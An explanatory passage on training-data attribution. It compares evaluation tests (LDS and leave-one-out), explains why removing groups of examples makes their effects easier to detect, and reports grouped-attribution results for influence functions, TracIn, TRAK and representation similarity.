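The two tests rank these four methods in the same order, but a method's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other. Influence functions have almost no success on the LDS test and moderate success on the leave-one-out test. Retraining noise and interactions between examples could both lower the LDS, and a few large effects can raise the leave-one-out figures, which are Pearson correlations.

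### Attribution to groups

Removing several examples together makes their effect easier to detect, especially when they all change the measurement in the same direction. Suppose 100 CIFAR-10 images each have the typical effect of 0.005s. If they all help the query, their combined effect is about 0.5s, and detecting it takes fewer than 70 runs in each group. If their effects have random signs, the combined effect is typically only about 0.05s, and detecting it takes nearly 7,000 runs in each group.

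*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) removes random groups for this reason and averages over several seeds for each group. It warns that removing too small a share of the data leaves too little signal. Choosing groups by their attribution scores can make the effect much stronger. Li and colleagues scored 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text for each of ten queries. Removing the 128 highest-scoring blocks for a query, about 0.06% of the data, raised the query's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by about 0.9 on average, though they used only three seeds for each removal. The result supports using the scores to find influential groups, but it does not show how much each block contributed.

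One can also keep the single-example scores and report averages for meaningful groups. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, did this for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They trained it on 5,000 synthetic tasks, each with a record of how it was generated, such as whether it had missing values or a misleading shortcut. They measured stability by the rank correlation between scores from different seeds and checkpoints:

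| Method | Individual tasks | Grouped by how the tasks were generated |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Grouping helped every method, but Bouadi and colleagues describe the gain as modest. One reason may be that averaging reduces real differences along with the noise, since helpful and harmful tasks in the same group partly cancel out.

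They also tested the scores by removing tasks and retraining. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores lowered the model's ROC-AUC, a measure of classification performance, by 0.013. Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs. Comparing the rankings with the group labels was a less reliable test of influence. When the behaviour to explain was the model's response to shortcuts, TracIn ranked more shortcut tasks near the top than influence functions did, but removing the shortcut tasks it ranked highest did less damage.

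Bouadi and colleagues also caution that the effect of removing a set of examples may not equal the sum of its members' effects, as with the near-duplicates discussed earlier. Retraining can then detect the group's effect, but there is no unique way to divide it among the members.
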